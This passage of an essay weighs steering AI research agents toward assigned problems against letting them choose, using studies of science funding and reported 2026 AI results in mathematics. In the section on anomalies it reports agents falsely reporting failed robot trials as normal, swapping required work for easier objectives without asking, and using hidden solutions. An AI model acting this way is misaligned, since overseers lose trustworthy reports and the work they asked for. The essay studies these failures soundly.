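An agent could still be cautious for other reasons. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study in which doctoral students picked up their supervisors' attitude to risk and kept it for ten years after finishing, even when they changed universities and topics. Agents learn from published research, so they might pick up researchers' caution even if they have nothing to fear. Training that rewards them for finishing tasks could make them more cautious. But such an agent would be cautious in choosing problems as well as in solving them, so giving it more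 freedom wouldn't help, though assigning it a risky problem might.

The people in charge of agents do have careers, so a manager who has to justify a large computing bill may prefer problems that are sure to yield something, and stop a long run too early. Committees make this caution worse. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with equal scores. The average success rate was 21.4%. A panel choosing problems for agents would probably lean the same way. Some funders are trying a "golden ticket", which lets each panelist fund one proposal whatever the others think, and simulations suggest that it helps.

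Human scientists can also pursue ideas that a funder has rejected. Of the scientists who applied unsuccessfully for a Pioneer award, 80% pursued at least part of their idea anyway, using other grants or no grant at all. AI agents may lack this option, because an agent can't take an idea to another funder if its operator turns it down. When one company or agency directs thousands of agents, its bad choices could therefore do more damage than those of a single funder among many.

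### What the funder doesn't know

Howell and colleagues explain the Air Force results mainly by what officials didn't know. Firms offered technologies that the military hadn't heard of or hadn't realized it could use, so no official could have written a competition asking for them. This explanation applies Polanyi's premise about scattered knowledge to commerce. Open awards did more for firms outside the defense industry, whose work officials were less likely to know, which supports the explanation. Winning raised these firms' chance of a military contract by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 9.4 in the corresponding sample of all firms.

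A director of research agents can be just as ignorant as an Air Force official. But the benefit of letting agents choose their own problems depends on whether they know anything the director doesn't. Each firm had spent years on its own product, so it could know things the officials didn't. Copies of one model start out with the same knowledge, and the director can ask any of them for it.

Suppose each of 500 firms has an independent 1% chance of owning something useful that the funder has never heard of. The probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. If 500 identical agents each have a 1% chance of having such an idea, but either all of them have it or none do, the probability is still 1%, and an open competition among them is hardly worth holding. Real copies differ more than this, because their answers vary and each may have seen different results. But Bisht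 and colleagues found only a little more variety among different companies' models than within a single one, so real agents are probably closer to the identical agents than to the independent firms.

Agents that have spent months in different laboratories could, like the firms, know more than the director, at least until the director reads their records. Even then, the director can do what the Air Force did, which was to ask for proposals, choose among them, and pay the winners to do what they had proposed. The Air Force stopped naming the technology in advance but could still reject proposals. Doing this with agents takes very little money, since an agent can write a proposal in minutes and nobody has to pay a firm to prepare it.

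## What it costs to move a researcher to a new problem

A funder that names a topic hopes to attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. Those researchers have to learn a new literature, perhaps buy new equipment, and give up some of the advantage they had in their old subject. If switching is difficult, steering can lose discoveries even when the funder picks a good problem. Economists have measured this difficulty by how much money it takes to get scientists to switch, and by how well their work does when they do.

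### The price of a small change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of switching topics from applications to the NIH. The agency mostly runs open competitions, but it also issues targeted calls, each with its own budget. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists could change subjects at no cost, they would apply wherever they expected the most money, until no competition paid better than another. So if calls on distant topics have to offer more money to attract applicants, the difference measures what switching costs those scientists.

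Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm designed to find related medical articles. For two documents $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{1/f_j},$$

where $\lambda_{j,x}$ depends on how often topic $j$ comes up in document $x$, and $f_j$ is how common the topic is in general. Rare topics count for more. If one topic appears in 1% of papers and another in 0.01%, sharing the second adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal.

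The data covered 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a funding call, and the scientist applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. After allowing for expected competition, Myers found that a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000. Most of the response came from scientists whose past work was already very close to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

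The online appendix shows how small a change of one standard deviation is. For a scientist whose latest paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a next project of average similarity would be about as close to that paper as testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be something like testing a dengue vaccine in the same species. By Myers's estimate, expected funding (the size of the award times the chance of getting it) would have to be four times as high for the scientist to be as willing to do the average project as the closer one. Someone with a 25% chance of $400,000 would need something like a 50% chance of $800,000, which raises expected funding from $100,000 to $400,000.

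The NIH didn't offer anything like this. First-year awards from targeted calls were only about 9% larger than those from open competitions, so the calls must have attracted mainly researchers who already worked on similar problems.

The fourfold figure may also overstate the cost of moving a researcher. A former director of the National Institute of Mental Health described targeted calls as a way to open neglected fields and to fund risky work that peer reviewers might mark down. If the NIH gave bigger budgets to topics that scientists thought unpromising, scientists would seem less responsive to money than they are.

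### Finding people who are already close

Myers concluded that the higher productivity of applicants to targeted grants may have more than offset the extra cost of getting researchers to switch topics. Before applying, applicants to targeted calls and open competitions had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author, 17.3 and 17.5 respectively. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published 10.3 such papers on average, compared with 9.0 for applicants to open competitions.

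Those averages include people who didn't win, so they can't show that targeted grants work better. In the comparison with the most controls, Myers found that winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by the same 7.3%. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers get, so it is a poor measure of breakthroughs. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, read Myers's results as showing that targeted calls did well because of the science and scientists they attracted, not because of how they were run.

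A funder can therefore avoid much of the switching cost by hiring researchers who already work on similar problems. That works only if such researchers exist and have time. If a funder wants far more work than the specialists in a topic can do, it has to bring in other researchers.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, looked at what happens to the work of people who do move. They studied 25.8 million papers and measured how far each one departed from its authors' earlier research. The measure, which they call a pivot, compares the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the researcher's earlier papers cited:

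$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{r \cdot s}{\|r\|\,\|s\|},$$

where $r$ and $s$ are lists of how often the old and new work cite each journal. It is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if none of the journals overlap. The table gives an invented example of a virologist who writes one of three new papers.

| Citations to | Earlier work | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
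|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virology journal | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| An immunology journal | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| An economics journal | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Pivot | | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

For paper B, the lists overlap only in immunology, so the top of the fraction is $6 \times 6 = 36$. Each list has length 10, so the pivot is $1 - 36/(10 \times 10) = 0.64$.

Papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers with the largest pivots. If these figures are taken literally, a funder who made researchers move that far would need each remaining breakthrough to be worth about 3.4 times as much as before to break even.

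But that ratio is too high to use as an estimate of how much a move harms a researcher's work, because people who pivot a lot may differ from people who don't. They may be less successful researchers looking for a better subject, or may divide their time among several. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty was much smaller but did not disappear. That smaller penalty is the better guide for a funder, who wants to know how a move will affect a given scientist's work.

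Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in patents, where they measured pivots by technology class instead of by journal. Inventors who moved further from their earlier work produced patents with less impact, including in the market. The penalty has grown over the past five decades in both science and patenting. One likely reason is that every field now has more for a newcomer to learn.

The penalty isn't specific to steering, because most researchers in the data chose their own pivots, and scientists who move freely lose expertise too. Freely chosen moves can also go well, at least with good support. The Howard Hughes investigators moved further from their old subjects than similar scientists did and still published more highly cited papers. To approximate unplanned moves, Hill and colleagues looked at events that pushed researchers out of an area, such as the retraction of work they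 had relied on, or pulled them into a new one. They found substantial penalties there too.

COVID-19 had the biggest pull, drawing scientists from many fields in 2020, often unusually far from their earlier work. Papers on COVID-19 were generally cited a lot, but those by researchers who had moved far were cited less than those by researchers who had already worked on related problems. A scientist could therefore lose citations by moving far and still gain some from the topic. This is roughly what Bernal would have expected of a well-chosen problem, though citations during a pandemic partly reflect how many other people were writing about the same topic.

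In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarize a published evaluation of an earlier version of the study. The evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough. If a move leads to a poor first paper and three good later ones, judging each paper separately can make the move look like a mistake. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the penalty, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields. A virologist who starts citing a new virology journal has "pivoted" a little without changing subject, while one who moves to a very different virus may keep citing the same journals. Such errors would probably obscure the penalty more than create it, so the timing of rewards seems the more serious worry.

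### After the grant ends

Scientists whom a funder pays to change topics may later return to their old ones. Mancuso and Broström report that, in Myers's data, winners of targeted NIH grants at first published papers very similar to what the call had asked for, but that this similarity declined after a few years. According to Science|Business, the Research on Research Institute compared scientists' publications before, during and after targeted grants in Switzerland and Norway, and concluded that the calls did not change what scientists studied in the longer term.

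In Sweden, targeted funding may not have changed researchers' topics even at first. Mancuso and Broström studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran from 2011 to 2018. For each call, they compared winners, losing applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied, measuring how close each person's published work was to the text of the call. Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did. But the study found no evidence that winners moved faster than losers, and differences in how much they published didn't explain this result. The lack of a shift was especially marked among junior and male winners.

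Writing an application may be enough to get researchers interested in a topic, and those who lose may find other money to pursue it. In that case, the call steered everyone who applied. Or applicants may already have been heading toward the topic, in which case the call steered nobody. Either way, the grants themselves did little to change what researchers worked on.

*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) finds a weaker version of the same pattern in large European Union and NIH programs. Funders' strategies clearly changed which projects they funded, but had a more moderate effect on the topics of the resulting papers. Scientists can describe old work in a new way to suit a funding call, which takes much less effort than changing the work.

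These studies suggest that targeted calls change what researchers work on less than the calls' titles imply. That weakens the objection that targeted funding draws scientists away from better work, but it also makes such funding less useful to a planner. It also makes targeted and open funding harder to compare. In France, Carayol and Lanoë found in 2017 that research funded through open calls got more citations than research funded through themed ones. If the themed calls barely changed what people worked on, the gap can't be due mainly to researchers switching topics.

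A scientist who spends three years solving the funder's problem and then returns to their old topics has still done what the funder wanted.

### Moving an agent

Most of what makes it hard for a scientist to change problems doesn't apply to a research agent. A virologist who takes up economics has to spend months or years reading. A model has already learned something about both subjects in training, and an operator can give it another field's recent papers in minutes. It has no preference for its old subject, so nobody has to quadruple the funding to get it to move. An operator can also copy an agent, including its notes, and set the copy to work on something else while the original carries on. The old problem then loses only the computing time the copy uses, whereas it loses a specialist when a scientist moves.

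The falling success of human pivots may also have causes unrelated to knowledge. Newcomers to a field lack the colleagues who know and cite an established researcher's work. Agents don't build a personal following in one field, so they don't lose one by moving. Part of the raw gap between 7.4% and 2.2% also comes from differences between people who pivot and people who don't, which can't arise among identical copies. The penalty within a person's own career is smaller, and only some of it could carry over to agents.

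Some switching costs remain. Myers notes that single pieces of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000. An agent that moves from vaccines to batteries needs different equipment, just as a scientist would. Because journals seldom publish failures, as Bisht and colleagues noted, an agent loaded with a field's literature may also repeat many approaches that have already failed. These problems matter little in pure mathematics, but they could make up most of the switching cost for a problem that needs a wet laboratory. A director could reduce that cost by buying laboratory time and paying specialists to share their records of failures.

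Making it easier to switch problems doesn't guarantee that researchers will take up more distant ones. Chatbots presumably make it easier to write a grant proposal in an unfamiliar area, but Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more chatbot involvement were less distinctive at both agencies studied. At the NIH, they were also more likely to win funding. The study looked at people using AI, not agents working alone, but its findings are consistent with the clustering that Tang and Yang found when they told agents to explore.

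### Problems that suit the machine

An agent can lose output in a different way, because models may be worse at the new problem. Developers can train models most effectively in fields with plenty of examples and a quick way to check answers. Mathematics and programming have both, but in much of ecology the data are patchy and it may take ten seasons to find out whether a prediction was right. An agent moved from mathematical proofs to ecology could therefore make fewer discoveries, even though it keeps all its knowledge.

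Research done by agents shows signs of this unevenness. The hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October were in mathematics, the only field where Tang and Yang did not find AI ideas less varied than human papers. But their experiment measured how varied the ideas were, not how many would have worked, and OpenAI's release included no comparable effort in another science.

A fair test of this unevenness would need human results on the same problems, because agents may solve fewer problems in one field only because that field is harder. Suppose agents solve 30% of the problems they attempt in mathematics and 10% in ecology. If human specialists given the same time would solve 15% and 5%, the agents solve twice as many as people do in both fields, and ecology is just harder. If the specialists would solve 20% in each, the agents are better than people in mathematics and worse in ecology.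 Only the second case shows a weakness specific to the agents.

A director deciding where to send agents can ignore this distinction, though, and consider only how many discoveries they will make in each field. If agents succeed 30% of the time in mathematics and 10% of the time in ecology, a result in ecology has to be worth more than three times as much as one in mathematics to justify the move. The same would be true if the agent had picked ecology for itself. Agents make fewer discoveries there because the problems are harder for them, so letting them choose avoids the loss only if they choose easier problems.

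Gaps in expertise are harder to fill with AI agents than with people. The NIH could fill a gap in virology by finding a scientist who already worked in a related field. If a model is poor at planning fieldwork, all its copies are too, so running more of them doesn't supply the missing skill. A director could use a different company's model, but it may have similar gaps.

On the other hand, fixing the weakness once fixes it for every copy, whereas a thousand scientists who change fields each have to learn the new one. If it takes 10,000 hours of computing to train a model for a neglected field and 1,000 copies then work there, that is 10 hours per copy. Getting the data and the tests is harder, which is why Spelda and Stritecky's point about benchmarks matters. If developers have a good test of ecological research to train against, agents may not stay weak at it for long. Until then, directors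 who assign agents to such problems should expect fewer results than they would get in mathematics, even though moving the agents takes almost no resources.

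## Do targeted projects still produce unexpected discoveries?

Research on one problem often helps with another, and opponents of planning research have long used this as an argument. Vannevar Bush wrote in 1945 that medical discoveries had often come from "remote and unexpected sources". In 1997 Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, made a similar point when critics complained that the agency's spending didn't match the burden of each disease. On this view, a funder who holds scientists to a target will get fewer unexpected discoveries.

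Steering research toward chosen problems reduces accidental discoveries only if targeted research produces fewer of them than research on topics that scientists propose themselves. Stories like the discovery of penicillin can't show that it does, so the economist Bhaven Sampat and the science policy researcher Ohid Yaqub have treated this as a hypothesis to test. For decades nobody had the data to test it on a large scale, because the NIH had no standard way of sorting its grants by subject until 2008.

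### Where NIH research ends up

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, a study Sampat also worked on, compared the subjects of NIH grants with the subjects of the resulting papers. The NIH assigns categories to grants but not to papers, so they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a program on the abstracts of grants, so that it learned which words go with which categories.
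2. The program used the abstracts of papers from more than 90,000 grants, awarded between 2008 and 2016, to assign categories to those papers.
3. They counted a paper's category as unexpected if the grant didn't have it.

Suppose a grant's categories are cancer and genetics, and one of its papers falls under cancer, diabetes and obesity. Two of the paper's three categories are then unexpected.

Of about 1.2 million grant-paper pairs, 70% had at least one unexpected category. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as the two for tobacco, and merging similar ones reduced the figure to 58%. Allowing for the program's mistakes reduced these figures only to 66% and 55%. The results were almost the same for the top 1% of papers by citations. But only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant, so most researchers did at least some work on the subject they were funded to study.

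Papers from targeted calls were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than papers from other grants to have an unexpected category, after adjusting for factors such as the grant's size and age. Disease-oriented grants had fewer spillovers. The share of their categories that were unexpected was 3 to 4 points lower in the main analysis. The share was also lower for clinical grants, although their papers were slightly more likely to have at least one unexpected category. All these differences are small, and Aslan and colleagues don't claim that the type of grant caused them. Still, the result for targeted calls doesn't fit the argument against planning, which implies that they should have clearly fewer spillovers.

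An unexpected category need not be a discovery, however. A cancer researcher who tests a familiar drug on diabetic patients adds a category but may find nothing new. As Aslan and colleagues acknowledge, such a result may not have surprised the investigators either. Many papers credit several grants, so the 1.2 million pairings involve only about 716,000 different papers. A paper that credits both a cancer grant and a diabetes grant could count as unexpected for both grants, even if the researchers had planned it that way.

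The extra spillovers from targeted calls may also arise because scientists sometimes describe old work in a new way to suit a call, or drift back to their old subject after winning the grant. Either habit would produce papers in categories that the grant didn't have. So the study is good evidence that targeting doesn't confine researchers to the target, but weaker evidence that they make accidental discoveries.

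### From grants to patents

Patents are a better sign that somebody found a use for the research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) linked NIH grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to patents that drug and biotechnology companies took out between 1980 and 2012. It included patents for any disease, so the results could include uses that the funder hadn't intended.

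The NIH may give more money to areas that are already promising, where companies would have patented more anyway. To separate the effect of funding from the effect of promise, the researchers used the luck involved in how the agency awards grants. Committees organized by scientific field score the applications. The NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then each fund their applications in order of rank until their money runs out. As in the Air Force competitions, results near the cutoff are largely luck, so an area should win about half of its applications there. Suppose an area has ten applications near the cutoff, each for $1.6 million. It would expect to win five, worth $8 million. If it wins seven, it receives $3.2 million more than expected, for reasons unrelated to its promise.

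Using these windfalls, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents, with a wide margin of error. This count includes patents that cited papers similar to the funded ones, as well as patents that cited the funded papers themselves. About half were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The exact share is uncertain. The windfall method gave 1.4 extra patents for the same disease and 2.2 for others, while a simpler comparison gave 2.7 and 2.3. (These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to the total.)

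The study didn't compare targeted calls with other grants, so it can't show whether targeting reduces these spillovers. It does suggest how they often happen. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute that pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which could also help people working on tissue regeneration. The frog researchers don't have to notice the connection or be allowed to work on regeneration, as long as they publish and someone else reads the paper. Assigning a problem to an AI agent needn't prevent this kind of spillover if its operator releases the results.

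### Finding something else, or finding another way

Other accidents depend on the person doing the work. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) started from the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton and sorted more than a hundred stories of accidental discovery into four types, according to whether people had a problem in mind and what their discovery solved.

| Type | Problem in mind | What the discovery solved | Example |
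|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Officials investigating a wartime release of mustard gas noticed that soldiers' white blood cells had fallen, which led to chemotherapy |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulfur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | A chemist studying the general properties of sugar found an artificial sweetener on his hands |
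| Stephanian | No | A problem nobody had posed yet | Hans Christian Ørsted saw an electric current move a compass needle, years before anyone used the effect in a telegraph |

Two of Yaqub's four types of serendipity start with a targeted search, so he concludes that serendipity doesn't necessarily weaken the case for targeting. His collection of stories can't show how common each type is, and Merton himself suspected that many of them were exaggerated.

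Mertonian accidents solve the assigned problem, so a planner should welcome them. The NIH study would not count most of them, because a paper about an unexpected cure for the targeted disease still falls in the expected category. Having a target may even make such accidents more likely, since someone with no interest in the problem might throw the evidence away. The cancer researcher Judah Folkman was already looking for substances that stop blood vessels from growing when his team noticed that a fungus had contaminated a dish of vessel cells and halted their growth.

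A Walpolian accident is different because someone has to be willing to change the target. Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina, a heart condition, when reports from its trials showed that the drug worked poorly for angina but treated erectile dysfunction. The company could switch because it wanted a drug it could sell and cared little which disease it treated. A team rewarded only for progress on angina would have recorded a failure and dropped the drug.

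### Whether agents act on anomalies

Many research agents are in the same position as that angina team. A scientist on a targeted grant can follow an odd result because it might lead to a good paper, even if it isn't what the funder wanted, but an agent scored only on its assigned target gains nothing by doing so. Bisht and colleagues argue that an agent with a single objective is likely to discard anomalous results instead of using them to reconsider the objective.

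Several tests from 2026 suggest that agents often see something unexpected and then do nothing about it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' computer environments. On one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On another, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that would display the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The experiment tests for Mertonian accidents, because the unexpected find would have helped with the assigned task. The models weren't among the best available, and some agents may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating.

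*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test of newer models. It gave agents 26 problems from fields such as neuroscience and plasma physics. Each began with a puzzling observation, and the agents ran experiments, mostly in simulators, to find a mechanism that explained it. The mechanisms found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra predicted new data about as well as those found by human scientists (47.4% against 48.8%). But they supported only 29.4% of the insights on a list prepared with experts, compared with 69.7% for the human ones. The best agent on this measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, reached 42.4%.

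The comparison favors people, because the list drew partly on what human scientists had already found, and the agents had only four hours per problem. The experts who read the agents' records still found specific lapses. On a problem about a fusion reactor, Fable 5.1 identified a numerical setting as a possible cause of one of its results, but didn't change the setting to check. The agents were told that another scientist would judge their insights as well as their predictions, so a narrow scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

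Agents also sometimes keep answers that the evidence no longer supports. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence behind the correct answer to a set of problems. Agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that reported all 1,280 trials of a simulated robot as normal, although the robot never touched its target object.

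*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) slipped false findings into simulated neuroscience projects and counted how often agents immediately asked to repeat the study. The agents rarely asked to repeat a study whose result was true, so they could tell true findings from false ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to act on the difference. Their rate of asking to repeat studies with false findings sometimes fell below the roughly 50% that models achieved when asked directly whether such findings were valid. That comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because guessing would achieve 50% on a yes-or-no question. The models also date from 2025.

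Some agents do test what they discover by accident. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent on a simulated island, which once climbed onto a ledge that had seemed too high. To find out how high it could climb, Eko removed one of the blocks it had stood on and tried again. But Eko sometimes settled too quickly on an appealing explanation.

### Permission to depart from the brief

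The obvious remedy is to assign a problem but let the agent report or pursue anything else it finds. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, came close to testing whether models report such findings, though in medicine. Shin gave models written descriptions of scans that mentioned both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the life-threatening problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The narrow request therefore led the models to omit information they could have given.

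The effect depended on the model. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second problem in 96% of cases even when told not to mention anything else. That is encouraging, but a model might be less willing to go beyond its instructions to report a strange reading in a chemistry experiment, because it is less alarming than a collapsed lung.

Giving agents permission to explore has a smaller effect than giving them permission to report. When Geng and colleagues told Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also be useful for future exploration, the part of its score from insights rose by 10.0 points on one problem and 7.9 on another. Giving it the list of insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points, but nobody can write such a list for discoveries they don't expect. Engländer and colleagues also found that instructions to investigate helped, but even under the best settings,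 agents ignored most of the solutions they found.

Agents that are free to depart from the brief may also use that freedom to do less work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open research problems, reports that they sometimes replaced the required work with an easier comparison or a narrower objective without asking. A director could let agents add to the assigned work but require approval before they replace any of it.

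It may be better to have a second model look for unexpected findings than to rely on the working agent to report them. Shin gave one model's narrow reports to a second model, which looked for anything important that the first had left out. The second model recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases, and raised a false alarm in about 12% of cases where there was nothing to find. A research director could have a reviewer check every agent's records in the same way and keep what *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls an "anomaly register", a list of unexplained observations and the theories they challenge.

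False alarms would be a bigger problem in research, where important anomalies are rare. If one run in 100 contains an important anomaly and the reviewer performs as it did for Shin, the director gets about 13 alerts per 100 runs, 12 of them false. Checking them all is easy in mathematics or computing, but not if each check takes a month in a laboratory. Ranking the alerts by how surprising they are would help only somewhat. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) presents an agent that chooses what to explore using a measure of surprise based on a language model, and this measure agreed with human judgments 67% of the time.

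Following up anomalies also takes time from the assigned problem. In the invented example from the start, 100 steered runs made 7 discoveries worth 2 units each, or 14 units in total. If agents spent a tenth of their time on anomalies and made a tenth fewer of the assigned discoveries, they would lose 1.4 units, which one side discovery of that value per 100 runs would offset. We don't know whether agents would find one that often, because none of these tests gave the same research agents both a strict brief and a loose one and counted the discoveries outside the assigned problem.

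## What AI has discovered on problems that people picked

AI agents have made major discoveries on problems that people gave them, whatever they may have overlooked along the way. Most of the clearest cases of 2026 are in mathematics, where the questions are public and often decades old, so there is no doubt that people posed them. In the best-known case in biology, the people involved disagree about how much of the choosing was human.

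### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In the largest case, OpenAI announced in October that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it had compiled the list. Epoch AI created a much smaller set by asking working mathematicians to propose problems, having an editorial board review them, and keeping only those whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI may have done something similar, or it may have had a model collect open problems from the literature.

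The list included famous problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, though AI models made that ranking. Even if all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the model succeeded on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. Either important problems were no harder for it than obscure ones, or OpenAI put more effort into the important ones.

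The overall rate depends on what counts as a success. The table uses the figures Leech and colleagues gave four days after the release.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs | about 156 | 3.9% |
| "Fields Medal level" | at least 3 | 0.08% |

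OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 other proofs. Even if each withdrawn manuscript had been the only one for its problem, the withdrawals would lower the rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. The choice of problems affects the rate far more. Leech and colleagues put the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%, and a list of easier problems would presumably raise it again.

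They also estimate, very roughly, that the computing for an average result was worth $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the true figure is about 11 times as high (4,000/372), or $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lay between 0 and 1, but had never ruled out a strip of constant width inside that range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the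 number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote, in a post that TechSpot quotes. OpenAI noted that the 7/8 result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than the average three hours of computing. In November, a proof found with AI settled the full hypothesis.

### Freedom within an assigned problem

OpenAI gave its models less help in October than in February, when it tried ten problems set by outside mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, its researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. In October, almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. The model had also improved by then, so the comparison can't show that less guidance helped. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published only ten of the October prompts, so the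 others may have hinted at an approach. But nobody could have put the key idea of a new proof into a prompt without already having that idea.

One of the model's results on an assigned problem is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, posed by Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does, unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked toward a proof for as long as he has known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "a completely new bizarre code". She still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code. The model's approach to an assigned problem was therefore far from the one a leading specialist had in mind,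 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed target keeps research on familiar ground.

Other proofs apply human methods to new problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behavior. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human specialist in the second problem's subject might never have read those papers. This supports the view that an agent loses little by moving between problems, at least within mathematics. It also shows how much the model relied on human work. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians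 to need months to find out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly recombine old ones.

Some of the results also depend on one another, even though the problems came from an assigned list. This part of the work looks more like Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle than like shelling peas. One paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That paper relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers cite the result on the zeta function.

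### Questions with unexpected answers

A person who assigns a question doesn't have to know the answer or even guess it correctly. In May, an OpenAI model helped find a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. Marcus discusses this result in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Of the 372 results in October, 78 were counterexamples. Another result answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, which was whether, for any operation on a set of quantum bits, some classical source of information would let a quantum computer carry it out quickly. The model proved that there always is such a source, the opposite of what most researchers expected.

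The biggest surprise was about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications, because the answer has $n^2$ entries and each needs $n$ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is roughly the smallest power for which $n^\omega$ operations are enough when $n$ is very large. It can't be less than 2, since a computer has to write down all $n^2$ entries. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

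*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and that outside researchers have since proved again that it works. On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by $2^\omega$, where $\omega$ is the exponent. This factor is 8 for the schoolbook method, about 5.2 for the previous record, and about 4.8 for the new method. The proof rules out the factor of 4 that people had hoped for.

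If a director had told an agent to prove that the exponent is 2, the task would have been impossible. Asking for the exponent's value allows the answer 9/4. Assigned questions should therefore allow any answer, including one that shows the director was wrong.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

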